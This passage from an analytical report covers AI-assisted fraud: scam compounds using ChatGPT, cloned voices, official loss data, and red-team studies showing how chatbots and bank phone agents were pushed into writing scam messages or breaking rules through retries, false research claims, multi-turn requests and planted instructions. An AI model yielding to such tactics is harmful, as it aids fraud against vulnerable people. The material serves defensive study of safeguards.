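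Date Bait was closer to full automation than anything the compound insiders described. The fraudsters used ordinary ChatGPT accounts and also built their own chatbot through OpenAI's programming interface. For office work, they used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, help analyse the accounts, and produce daily reports on how much money each victim might still hand over. A few users who gave their occupation as "scammer" asked it for tax advice.

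The second operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The fraudsters posed as law firms that could recover the money, and some impersonated the FBI's complaint centre. They used ChatGPT to write advertisements and forge documents, such as a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. They used it most often for translation, sometimes asking for replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer.

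OpenAI's estimates of the harm are tentative because they rest largely on what the fraudsters typed. Their messages suggest that Date Bait dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and a scam worker may have reason to exaggerate results to a supervisor. The company credits Date Bait's targeted advertising, more than its AI-written text, with drawing people in. OpenAI's earlier reports describe similar work. One operation in 2025 contacted American men in the medical professions by replying to their posts about golf. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers deceptive job offers and a probable task scam from Cambodia, in which victims pay to unlock earnings that do not exist.

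Reports of this kind are biased toward hosted models, because a company can find misuse of models it hosts but cannot see what someone does with a downloaded model on a private computer. However many there are, such reports cannot show that fraudsters prefer hosted models. The compound interviews are valuable because they do not share this bias and still point to the use of a hosted assistant.

The February report describes one case of people using both ChatGPT and locally run models, though for political influence rather than fraud. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. They also described a wider programme that used locally run models, especially Chinese ones. That programme had hundreds of staff, and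 a small group of fraudsters may find it harder to switch to local models.

### Tools made or sold for crime

Some criminals buy AI tools from other criminals. The product may be a chatbot that supposedly has no restrictions, or a kit that handles more of the fraud. Sellers don't need to build their own model. They can pass each customer's request to a hosted model with added instructions meant to get round its safeguards, or they can download an open-weight model and train it not to refuse. The buyer may see no difference. If the seller uses a hosted model, the host can cut off all the buyers at once by closing the seller's account, but this doesn't work if the seller runs a downloaded model.

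The voice phishing kit that KnowBe4 reported is of the hosted kind because it runs on commercial services. Date Bait's receptionist was also a criminal chatbot on a hosted model, although its makers built it for their own use. In both cases the fraud depended on companies that could have refused service if they had recognised the customer.

In *The AI Deception Machine*, written testimony to a US Senate committee for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) argues that scammers can use AI tools that companies advertise openly, so AI-assisted fraud is not confined to overseas compounds, misused open-source models or "unlocked" chatbots from the dark web. The federation campaigns for stricter regulation of those companies, and the testimony does not measure how often fraudsters use each kind of tool. The cases from the compounds and from OpenAI support the claim that ordinary products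 are enough for fraud, but they do not rule out heavy use of open-weight models elsewhere.

### A cloned voice on voicemail

Voice cases usually become known through the victim, who cannot know what software the caller used. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reported one such case on 19 October. Scammers left a Florida resident a voicemail in what sounded like the voice of Steve Moser of the Osceola County sheriff's office, and they also used his picture. Moser's rank is uncertain, because the article calls him the sheriff but also quotes a Sheriff Chris Blackmon, and the local news story it is based on refers to a captain.

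The message was part of a familiar scam in which someone posing as a police officer claims that the victim has missed jury duty or faces arrest. Blackmon said that the scammers had cloned the voice. Cole does not say how much money, if any, was lost or name the software, so it is unclear whether the voice came from a hosted service or a downloaded model. A voicemail is also technically much easier to fake than a live call, because the system does not have to listen or reply. The scammers needed only a recording of Moser and a short script.

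The same scam works without any sign of AI. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* (2026) describes a 55-year-old woman who took a call in March from someone claiming to be a sergeant with the local sheriff's office. The caller said she had missed a trial and had two warrants against her, and she put cash into a bitcoin machine before realising it was a scam. The police account does not mention a synthetic voice. She may have spoken to a person or to software she mistook for one.

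Cole also mentions a much larger case from February, in which scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million. Fraudsters pursuing that much money can spend weeks preparing and pay for whichever tool works best. The software's price and convenience matter far more to someone who leaves thousands of voicemails about jury duty.

### What the official loss figures can show

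The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center that mention AI, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted. It counts 22,364 such complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all reported losses). People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these complaints but reported $352 million of the losses from them.

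Investment fraud accounts for most of the money lost. The table compares it with other types of fraud that might involve a caller.

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses to that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
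| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

The confidence and romance row includes "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. The FBI says that criminals use voice cloning in these scams and puts the losses at just over $5 million. The best-known form of AI scam call therefore accounts for about 0.6% of AI-related losses, at least in these complaints. The FBI's full breakdown by type is incomplete, with categories that add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, well short of the overall figures.

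The main difficulty is that the FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence, without having to establish that the criminal used any. Winters notes that investment fraudsters often claim that an AI will trade cryptocurrency for their customers at a large profit. A victim who reports such a scheme would mention AI even if the fraudster had only a website and a phone. This may help explain why the share is so much higher for investment fraud than for the other types, although the FBI also describes investment fraudsters using AI, for example to make fake videos of celebrities.

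The label also misses cases. Victims who did not recognise a synthetic voice, or who never learned that a chatbot wrote the messages, have no reason to mention AI. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. Given how poorly listeners did in the experiments, some complaints are likely to blame AI wrongly and others to miss it. Nobody knows which mistake is more common, so the true figure for AI-assisted fraud could be well above or below $893 million.

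The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a larger collection of reports. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, records 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. More than a million concerned impostors, who took over $3.5 billion. In a June press release, the FTC (2026) attributed about $920 million of that to people posing as government officials. These totals cannot be added to the FBI's, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre.

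The FTC sorts fraud by type of story, method of payment and how the fraudster first made contact. Text messages were the most common first contact, and scams that began on social media caused the largest losses, at over $2 billion. These categories don't distinguish calls made by people from calls made by programs. Even if a report described a robotic voice, investigators would need the caller's computer, or records from the companies that supplied the voice and the phone line, to identify the model.

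Most fraud victims do not report it. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FTC estimates that fraud could have cost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, compared with just over $12 billion in reported losses. If victims of AI calls report more or less often than other victims, the official data would also misstate the share of fraud that involves AI calls.

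The overall rise in losses is not a reliable sign of AI's effect either. Winters says that losses have exploded since generative AI became commercially available, and compares AI to kerosene on an existing fire, but the FBI figures in the same testimony show the fastest percentage growth before ChatGPT existed. Losses rose by 97% between 2019 and 2021, from $3.5 billion to $6.9 billion, then by 81% over the next two years and 67% over the two after that. The dollar increase was larger each time, and AI may well have contributed to the later increases.

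## How do safeguards on hosted assistants fail against fraud?

OpenAI forbids fraud and trains its models to refuse to help with it, yet workers in the scam compounds used ChatGPT every day. One reason is that models refuse inconsistently, a problem companies can reduce with better training. The other reason, which is harder to fix, is that a model often can't distinguish a fraudster's request from an honest one.

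### Why fraud is hard to refuse

A bank manager might ask an assistant for a short phone script about an unusual payment on a customer's account. A fraudster who plans to call the retired teacher could make the same request and get the same script. The harm depends on who makes the call and what they do with the answers, neither of which the model can observe. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) argue that an email's content alone generally does not reveal its intention, because malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form.

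If a bank and a fraudster send identical requests, and the model knows nothing else about them, it will refuse both equally often. Training it to refuse 90% of these requests from fraudsters would make it refuse 90% of them from banks too. Refusing everyone works better for requests such as instructions to make a nerve agent, which are dangerous in anyone's hands and which very few honest people need.

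Many fraudulent requests contain clues. The user may state the purpose outright, or ask for something an honest sender would not need, such as a web address that imitates a government site. Refusals can work in these cases, and most tests of fraud safeguards measure such refusals.

For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI shifted the focus of its training from whether to refuse a borderline request to whether the answer itself was safe. OpenAI reported that this improved safety, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and made the remaining failures less severe. The method suits subjects where the model can leave out the dangerous details and still be useful, but a polite message written in a bank's name has no such details to leave out.

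Adding more checks does not solve the problem if they all read the same text. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, says chatbots generally use three stages: filters examine the user's request, the model decides how to respond, and more filters examine the response. Gressel and colleagues showed the limits of this arrangement when they ran romance-baiting dialogues through three commercial filters, which found nothing wrong with the friendly conversation.

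Companies also have a commercial reason not to refuse too much. Willner told Reuters that companies balance over-enforcement against under-enforcement to keep their products competitive. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. Excessive refusals also hinder honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of people who defend computer systems, treats refusing legitimate security work and allowing a jailbreak as opposite failures that arise from the same trade-off.

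### Three kinds of failure

Some fraudsters falsely claim to be researchers or novelists, and the model cannot check. Anyone can type such a claim, so it is poor evidence on its own, but the model cannot safely dismiss every one because some are true. Heiding and Lermen, for example, needed fraudulent emails for real research. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that telling a model that the user had authorisation did not reliably reduce refusals and sometimes seemed to increase them. Models can therefore accept a fraudster's false claim and reject a security worker's true one.

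Other fraudsters spread their intent over many turns, so that each message looks harmless or the purpose emerges only after the model has started to help. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) found that GPT-4, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3 70B refused 84% to 100% of single requests but only 17% to 32% over a managed conversation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety document from September, gives a more recent example from cybersecurity. In ten sessions, testers asked the model only for general or harmless-looking tasks. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim. Six sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got one only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's contribution.

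A scam is much easier to assemble from parts than a software attack, which took the testers a lot of manual work. A fraudster can use a translated greeting and a polite reply to a customer's complaint as they are, and can put them in order without technical skill.

Many fraudsters, like the compound workers who wanted translations and polished drafts, do not need to deceive the model. Calling this a failure of refusal training is slightly misleading, because the training worked as its designers intended, although it did not prevent the fraud.

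### What happened when researchers asked six models for scam emails

Heiding and Lermen tested six models that were current in 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They sent each model 40 requests for messages that could defraud older people. Ten requests were openly fraudulent, ten were presented as research, ten were for a suspicious message with no mention of crime, and ten included a false statement that the safeguards were off. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the answers, counting one as compliant if it contained a usable scam message, even with a warning that the message was for education only. Heiding also worked on the study of how 4,100 people responded to recorded scams.

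GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least. Each of the other four models was at least 70% susceptible to one or more of the four approaches.

The 70% covers only the ten requests that used one approach, out of 40 in total, so it means seven successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89%. Using each model's worst result from the four approaches also makes the models look weaker than an average would. The results support a broad division between the two most resistant models and the others, but not a precise ranking.

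Some cases of "compliance" may also not have been mistakes. When a request mentions no crime, an honest person could want the same message, such as a relative's appeal for money. A model that refused all such requests would score well on the test but annoy people with real emergencies. Heiding and Lermen did not set out to measure this effect on honest users. They also tested only in English and at one point in 2025, and they sent the requests through the companies' programming interfaces without changing the default instructions.

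At least one safeguard failed on an unambiguous request. Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, wrote an email for the researchers after they openly stated in their request that the goal was to take people's money.

### Twelve clicks from 108 volunteers

The researchers then tested some of the AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers, recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. They told the volunteers that the study was about email behaviour, and sent each person one to three messages. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, which took them to a page explaining the study. Heiding and Lermen call these people "compromised", but none lost money or gave away bank details.

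Reuters compares the 11% with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients found that 5.8% of the test scam emails they sent to employees succeeded. But the 11% is a rate per person, while Proofpoint's figure is a rate per email. Measured per email, the rate for the older volunteers is about 4.5%. The groups and the emails differed too much for a close comparison, but the AI-written messages were not clearly more successful than ordinary test emails.

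The clicks came from messages written by three of the five chatbots. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 4.5% to 16.4% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1.2% to 10.1% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 0.8% to 21.8% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
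| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 10.4% |

All five ranges overlap, so the results don't establish that Meta AI was the most dangerous or ChatGPT the safest. The ranges are also too narrow, because the volunteers received only nine different emails between them. If one email happened to offer something that appealed to this group, it would raise the success rate of whichever chatbot wrote it. (The emails in the table add up to 269, one more than the total in the paper.)

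Reporters chose those nine emails from several dozen because they seemed the most likely to deceive, so the sample reflects the reporters' judgment as well as the chatbots' writing. Reuters says the study tested AI-written scams in general and did not compare the chatbots. A comparison would need an equal number of emails from each chatbot, based on the same scam story and not selected by hand.

Even a fair comparison of clicks would measure only part of the danger, because the trial included only messages the chatbots had agreed to write. A model that can write excellent scam emails but nearly always refuses may be less useful to a fraudster than a mediocre one that always complies.

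It is unclear whether the 11% click rate is too high or too low for real victims. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within days, which may have made them more cautious and lowered the rate. Choosing the most persuasive emails raised it, though a criminal would make the same choice. The click rate should not be applied to phone calls. The refusal results are more relevant to calls, because the same kind of language model writes the words for both emails and calls.

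### Asking again

Reuters reporters ran their own tests alongside the academic study, using six chatbots in ordinary conversation. The chatbots mostly refused requests that made clear the intention to defraud older people, but all six produced deceptive messages after mild persuasion or a simple false explanation. Four also gave detailed advice on running a fraud from start to finish. Reuters did not report how many attempts it made, so its tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

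The most useful finding is that the assistants' answers varied widely. Grok refused a request, then fulfilled the same one a few minutes later in a new session. ChatGPT and Meta AI did the same when a reporter presented a request as research for a novel, but Claude and Gemini consistently refused it. Gemini turned down one journalist who claimed to be a phishing researcher, then helped another who made a similar claim the same day.

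This variation may explain why the two sets of tests seem to give different results for GPT-5. Heiding and Lermen found it one of the two most resistant models, while Reuters had little trouble getting scam emails from it. The academics sent each request as a single message, but the reporters could continue the conversation. GPT-5 refused at first but complied when the tester politely repeated the request.

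Retrying makes a high refusal rate less reassuring than it sounds. If a model refuses a particular request with probability r each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it complies at least once in n attempts is

1 − rⁿ

A refusal rate measures single attempts, but a fraudster can keep trying and needs only one good script, which can be reused for thousands of calls. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in ten attempts is about 65%. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a model may refuse some requests every time. The provider may also notice repeated requests.

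In the newer tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this measure.

Companies can also fix specific failures. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters described the scam messages Gemini had written, but declined to give details. So some of the 2025 results were already out of date when readers first saw them.

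### Does speech add new weaknesses?

A speech model receives information that a text model does not, such as accent, volume and background noise, and each could in principle give an attacker another way to get past the safeguards. Li and colleagues, whose *Aegis* study tested companies' phone agents, review several 2025 tests in which research teams altered spoken requests with echoes, whispering, unfamiliar accents or changes of speed, then checked whether the models still refused. Li and colleagues object that most such tests put a jailbreak designed for text into a single spoken message. This may reveal a weakness in the underlying language model that the same request would expose in text.

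OpenAI's own results for spoken requests improved sharply this year. Its document on GPT-Live, the voice models it released in July 2026, compares them with the older Advanced Voice Mode on a scale from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest). The category closest to fraud is "illicit behaviour", which also covers other offences.

| Spoken requests about illicit behaviour | Older voice model | GPT-Live-1 | Older small model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
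|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from real users | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Written for the test | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The gain is probably real but smaller than it looks. OpenAI built the test around real users' cases that the older models had handled badly, so those models were bound to score poorly, and any new model with different weak points would have looked better. OpenAI warns that neither set of scores represents normal use. The test also compares two generations of voice models rather than speech with text, so it cannot show whether the older models failed because the requests were spoken.

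People hired to attack GPT-Live before its release also tried scams and manipulation. OpenAI reports that its later rounds of testing confirmed the fixes for the problems these testers found, but gives no separate result for scams.

These spoken attacks matter less in automated scam calls, because the person speaking to the model is the victim and the fraudster has already given the model its role in written instructions. In the ViKing study, rewording such instructions was enough to get past the safeguards. Tricks with accent or noise are useful mainly to someone who speaks to the model directly, such as a fraudster phoning a bank.

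### When the caller deceives a company's agent

A bank's phone agent, like an assistant asked for a phone script, has to decide whether to help someone whose identity it cannot see. In the *Aegis* simulations, an AI caller had up to ten turns to achieve its goal and could change tactics along the way.

Restricting the agents' access to customer records protected private information as completely as it protected the identity checks. Agents with direct access disclosed private information in 14% to 28% of attempts, depending on the model, while agents that could only query the database disclosed none.

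Restricting the agents' access to records did not stop callers from persuading them to break rules, for example by raising a credit limit. Callers could also plant false instructions that the agents later treated as genuine, which worked in 7% to 15% of attempts under restricted access. These attacks exploit a model's tendency to do what a caller asks, which restricting access to records does not change.

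The agents' instructions probably made the problem worse. The simulated bank told its agent to follow policies strictly, but also never to refuse or redirect customers who wanted banking information. It accepted a phone number and a security answer, such as a pet's name, as proof of identity. A real bank with stronger checks and an easy way to transfer a suspicious caller to a person might do much better.

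Li and colleagues also varied the caller's manner and voice. Impatient, friendly and confused callers had similar success, and switching between a male and a female voice changed the success rates by at most two percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that the small differences between voices may reflect a bias in the models, but differences this small could easily be chance. It is also unclear how many attempts each rate is based on, because the paper describes 50 attempts per model for each type of attack, but some of its rates, such as 10.4%, are impossible with 50 attempts.

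The two open-weight models, both Qwen models, were generally easier to manipulate than the five commercial ones. They gave callers unauthorised powers in 24% to 28% of attempts with direct access, compared with 6% to 14% for the commercial models. A company that runs its own open-weight phone agent may therefore need stricter limits on what the agent can do. The models are too old for their rates to be a good guide to the agents companies are installing now.

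### Are current models better at refusing fraud?

The companies' documents for 2026 models report general progress on safety but give few numbers for fraud alone. The most direct statement about fraud comes from OpenAI, which says that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud. This is relevant to automated scams because the model can take actions, but the comparison does not show how often it still helps.

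OpenAI's other tests of Astra are less direct evidence. Its fixed set of jailbreaks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks. Astra refused at high rates, and the same training may well help against fraudsters who use jailbreaks, but it would not affect requests that contain nothing objectionable.

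OpenAI also ran tests closer to the problem of intent spread across several messages. It gave Astra conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger was clear only from the whole conversation, and Astra showed significant gains. OpenAI also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. A fraudster's messages might be harder to recognise, because a request for customer-service wording can look ordinary even when read alongside many others.

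Anthropic reports how often Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to clearly harmful single requests in seven languages, with results combined across 16 policy areas. The rate was 94.67% through the programming interface with no added instructions and 99.53% in Anthropic's own app, which adds safety instructions. Harmful responses were therefore about 11 times as common through the programming interface, which someone building an automated caller would also more naturally choose. The tests left out the monitoring that Anthropic applies in normal service.

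The lower figure was nearly two percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5, an earlier release. Most of the drop came from questions about illegal drugs, and less of it from eating disorders and targeted violence, so it doesn't show that the model became worse at refusing fraud. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of legitimate requests through the interface and 0.34% in the app.

Anthropic's written observations are more informative about fraud than its overall scores. In long conversations, Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was somewhat more easily swayed than Mythos 5, an earlier model, by explanations that made a harmful request seem legitimate. It was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Anthropic adds that the problems in long conversations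 were not pervasive and that its app's instructions partly corrected them. But they are the same weaknesses that Reuters and Badhe found in 2025 models.

A new test of political influence campaigns is the closest parallel to a fraud that unfolds gradually. Simulated users asked for ordinary work, such as editing text or organising data, and revealed a deceptive purpose bit by bit. In one case the model helped with a campaign's legitimate messages but refused to produce the posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look independent. The model could recognise the deception because those items had little honest use, but many scam scripts would not contain such a clue.

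Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) highlights strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where a single successful misuse could do enormous harm. Fraud does its damage through many smaller crimes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would interrupt a lot of ordinary business writing.

The best recent evidence on fraud comes from outside the companies. In Squire's furniture experiment, most of the ten 2026 models acted as dishonest sellers and collected payments without any jailbreak. A model might behave differently with a human buyer, but the experiment shows that newer models do not reliably refuse to carry out a scam.

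The differences between companies have changed. Grok 4 was among the four more compliant models in the 2025 email test, while Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations in Squire's experiment. The tasks were too different to measure Grok's improvement, but a ranking from 2025 is unsafe to use for 2026 models. The same is true of the percentages from Heiding and Lermen and from Badhe. Newer training has probably made many of the simplest tricks less effective, but it has changed very little for a worker in a scam compound who wants a friendly message translated.

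## What can a provider do to stop fraud on its own service?

A model has no reason to refuse a request to translate a friendly greeting. But the company hosting the model also knows who opened the account, how they paid, what else they have asked for, and whether it has banned them before. A fraudster who wanted to use a hosted voice to phone the retired teacher would face controls based on this information from sign-up onward.

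### Opening an account

Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, announced the best-known test of voice-cloning services in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025). Four of the six companies it examined (Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript) required only a name, an email address or both to open an account, according to *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), the organisation's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Consumer Reports wants companies to collect credit card details as well, so that they can trace fraudulent audio to a customer.

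The price deters almost nobody. NBC Miami reported that a custom voice cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four companies. A payment card is useful because it ties the account to a bank customer and lets the company recognise the card if it is used again. This catches careless fraudsters and makes bans harder to evade. It doesn't stop people who pay with stolen cards, and a scam compound with hundreds of workers has plenty of real identities to use.

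Many people also reach a voice model through another business's app, so the provider knows the business but not its users. Speechify (2026) now lets business customers attach an anonymous identifier to each request, so that Speechify can block one abusive user instead of the whole business. The business assigns the identifier, which is optional, so a business that was a front for fraud could leave it out.

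### Reaching a phone line

A provider that connects calls can limit how many calls a new customer makes, how many run at once and which countries they reach. These limits restrict volume, which is the main advantage of automation. They would do little against fraudsters with one rich target, like those who got a private bank to transfer $108 million.

They also do nothing if the provider supplies only the voice, since anyone can play an audio file down an ordinary line.

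Limits based on location have a similar gap. Speechify refuses to clone voices for requests from some jurisdictions, but it checks the location of the server that sends the request, which may be far from the person using the app. Voices that customers have already cloned still work everywhere.

### Proving that the speaker agreed

The Consumer Reports testers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio on each of the six services. They succeeded easily on ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked them only to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to use the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak. According to NBC Miami, the testers got past Resemble's check with a recording, which left Descript as the only company with a somewhat effective safeguard.

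Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small and that some companies did not answer questions. These weaknesses matter little for the main finding, because even one successful attempt shows that a service does not check consent.

Speechify has since made the clearest change. By July 2026, it was asking speakers to read a script aloud in Speechify Studio, its product for creators and businesses, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). UCLA law students, who prepared the complaint for the FTC and state attorneys general, ran a new test and found that Studio accepted audio that did not match the script. The federation is campaigning against the company, but the finding is specific enough for others to check.

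In August, Speechify announced a stricter consent check for developers who use its programming interface. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that the speaker must read out a phrase issued for that occasion. Software then checks the words and compares the voice with the sample the customer wants to clone. On 23 September, Speechify switched off the old method, which required only a typed name and email address. The guide does not mention Studio, so the weakness described in the complaint may remain there.

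ElevenLabs has stronger checks for its better clones. Fora Soft (2026), a software company's buying guide, says an "instant" clone still requires only the user's word, about 30 seconds of audio and a $6 monthly plan. Customers can make a closer "professional" clone only of their own voice, and must read a text aloud within a time limit. ElevenLabs' *Safety* says the company also blocks cloning of celebrity and other high-risk voices, which protects a president but probably not a private person such as the teacher's son. There is less public evidence about what Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Descript have changed.

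A Turkish speech system from the company PatientDesk AI has the same division, and its developers have measured how well the stronger check works. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which is for phone assistants and narration. The developers keep the weights private, so customers have to clone voices through the company's service. For a professional clone, the speaker reads a sentence chosen at random from about three million. The sentence expires after 15 minutes, and software checks the words and the voice.

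In a test with 13 consenting speakers, the voice comparison wrongly accepted 0.45% of pairs of different people and wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine pairs. With only 84 genuine pairs, a single rejection would have been 1.2%, so the 0.5% is presumably an estimate from a fitted curve. A bigger limitation is that the speakers were not trying to imitate one another. The test therefore measures how often two people happen to sound alike, and is little guide to how the check would handle a good synthetic copy. Alania-2 will not generate speech for any sentence waiting to be used in a check, so a fraudster cannot use it to pass that check, though a clone from another company might still pass.

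Alania-2's instant clones need as little as three seconds of audio. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that the user's statement of consent is the only safeguard against misuse of these clones, and they plan to add live verification. A weaker check for these less accurate copies is reasonable if the danger rises with accuracy. But a scammer may not need the most accurate copy, since a phone line hides flaws and a frightened parent may not be listening for them.

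### Offering only preset voices

A provider can avoid the consent problem by not offering cloning. Alania-2's built-in voices, for example, belong to no real person. Without cloning, a fraudster can't use the service to imitate the teacher's son, provided that none of the preset voices imitates a real person. However, the complaint against Speechify describes a preset that the company had advertised as a "Barack Obama voice simulator", for which the Consumer Federation of America could find no licence.

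Preset voices are still enough for a scammer pretending to call from a bank, and they may also suit romance scams. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan pointed out that ElevenLabs advertised hundreds of "flirty" voices. For most of the scams in the FBI's figures, the fraudster needs a pleasant and believable voice, which every voice company sells.

### Checking the words

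Once the fraudster has a voice, the provider can still refuse particular requests. A company that supplies only speech can do this by filtering for phrases common in scams, as Brookman recommends. The UCLA students gave Speechify several well-known scam messages, and the service read all of them aloud without a warning. A simple filter would probably have caught these, but it would miss a fraudster who reworded them or who needed only an ordinary greeting such as "Good morning, how are you?"

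Speechify moderates the text customers send through its programming interface. When a language model supplies its reply bit by bit, Speechify voices each completed sentence as a separate request and moderates it separately. A demand for a security code might pass as harmless if the check did not include the caller's earlier claim to be from the bank.

A filter that checks the whole conversation could detect that a caller claimed to be from a bank, created urgency and then asked for a code, especially if one provider handles both the caller's words and the victim's replies. It would still miss the early weeks of a friendship scam, and it could flag a bank's real calls.

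### Why most alarms are false

Fraud is presumably rare among conversations on a large service, so even a good filter is difficult to use. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its filter catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

True alarms: 90% × 100 = 90

False alarms: 1% × 999,900 = 9,999

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged conversations are fraudulent, which is less than 1%. If the provider cut off every flagged conversation, it would interrupt 111 honest ones for each fraudulent one it stopped.

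Account history can narrow the search. Suppose that 80% of the flagged frauds come from accounts with another warning sign, such as a payment card that a banned user also used, but only 2% of the wrongly flagged conversations do. Suppose also that human reviewers then read the flagged conversations from accounts with such a sign, recognise 90% of the frauds and mistake 5% of the honest conversations for fraud.

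| Stage | Frauds still flagged | Honest conversations still flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Filter and account history | 72 | 200 | 26% |
| Filter, account history and human review | 65 | 10 | 87% |

At five minutes per conversation, the reviewers need about 23 hours for 272 cases, compared with 841 hours for all 10,089. Achieving this accuracy means missing 35 of the 100 frauds.

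Human review is also slow. The call to the retired teacher lasted four minutes, so a reviewer would probably have reached it after the money was gone. To interrupt a call in progress, a provider has to rely on software, which raises many more false alarms. Those mistakes are easier to tolerate if the response is mild, such as a spoken safety message that delays an honest caller by only a few seconds.

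### Monitoring across accounts

Fraudsters commit fraud repeatedly, so a provider can learn more from several alarms on one account than from a single alarm. Suppose the 100 fraudulent conversations come from five accounts with 20 conversations each, and every honest account also has 20. The filter would flag about 18 conversations on a typical fraudulent account and none on most honest ones. If the provider investigated only accounts with five or more alarms, it would almost certainly find all five fraudsters and usually disturb no honest customers.

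That calculation assumes false alarms fall on honest customers at random, which is too optimistic. A firm that trains bank staff with simulated scam calls would set off the filter in nearly every conversation. The calculation also fails if fraudsters open a new account for each call, because no account would then collect more than one alarm. To link those accounts, the provider needs something they share, such as a card, a device, a script or a cloned voice. Stronger checks at sign-up therefore make later monitoring more effective.

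OpenAI found the Cambodian operations among its own users, so this kind of monitoring can work. But if a group writes its messages with one company's assistant and reads them aloud with another company's voice model, each provider may see too little to act.

### Banning accounts

Banning an account stops only that account, usually after it has done some harm. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote. GZERO Media reports that ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the voice, banned the account responsible and added a list of "no-go" voices the following month. The ban came after the calls had gone out, but the list may have prevented similar ones.

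How much a ban costs a fraudster depends mostly on how quickly it comes. If replacing a banned account costs $6 in fees and effort, a ban after 300 calls adds two cents to the cost of each call. A ban after ten calls adds 60 cents per call, which is more than the 39 cents that each of ViKing's attack calls cost. A provider that bans thousands of accounts slowly may therefore deter less fraud than one that bans fewer accounts within minutes.

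Outsiders cannot tell which companies act quickly against fraud. In its letters to ElevenLabs and Lovo, the Joint Economic Committee asked how many users each company had banned for scams, how it kept them from returning and when it reported them to the police. The companies do not appear to have published their answers.

### Helping investigators

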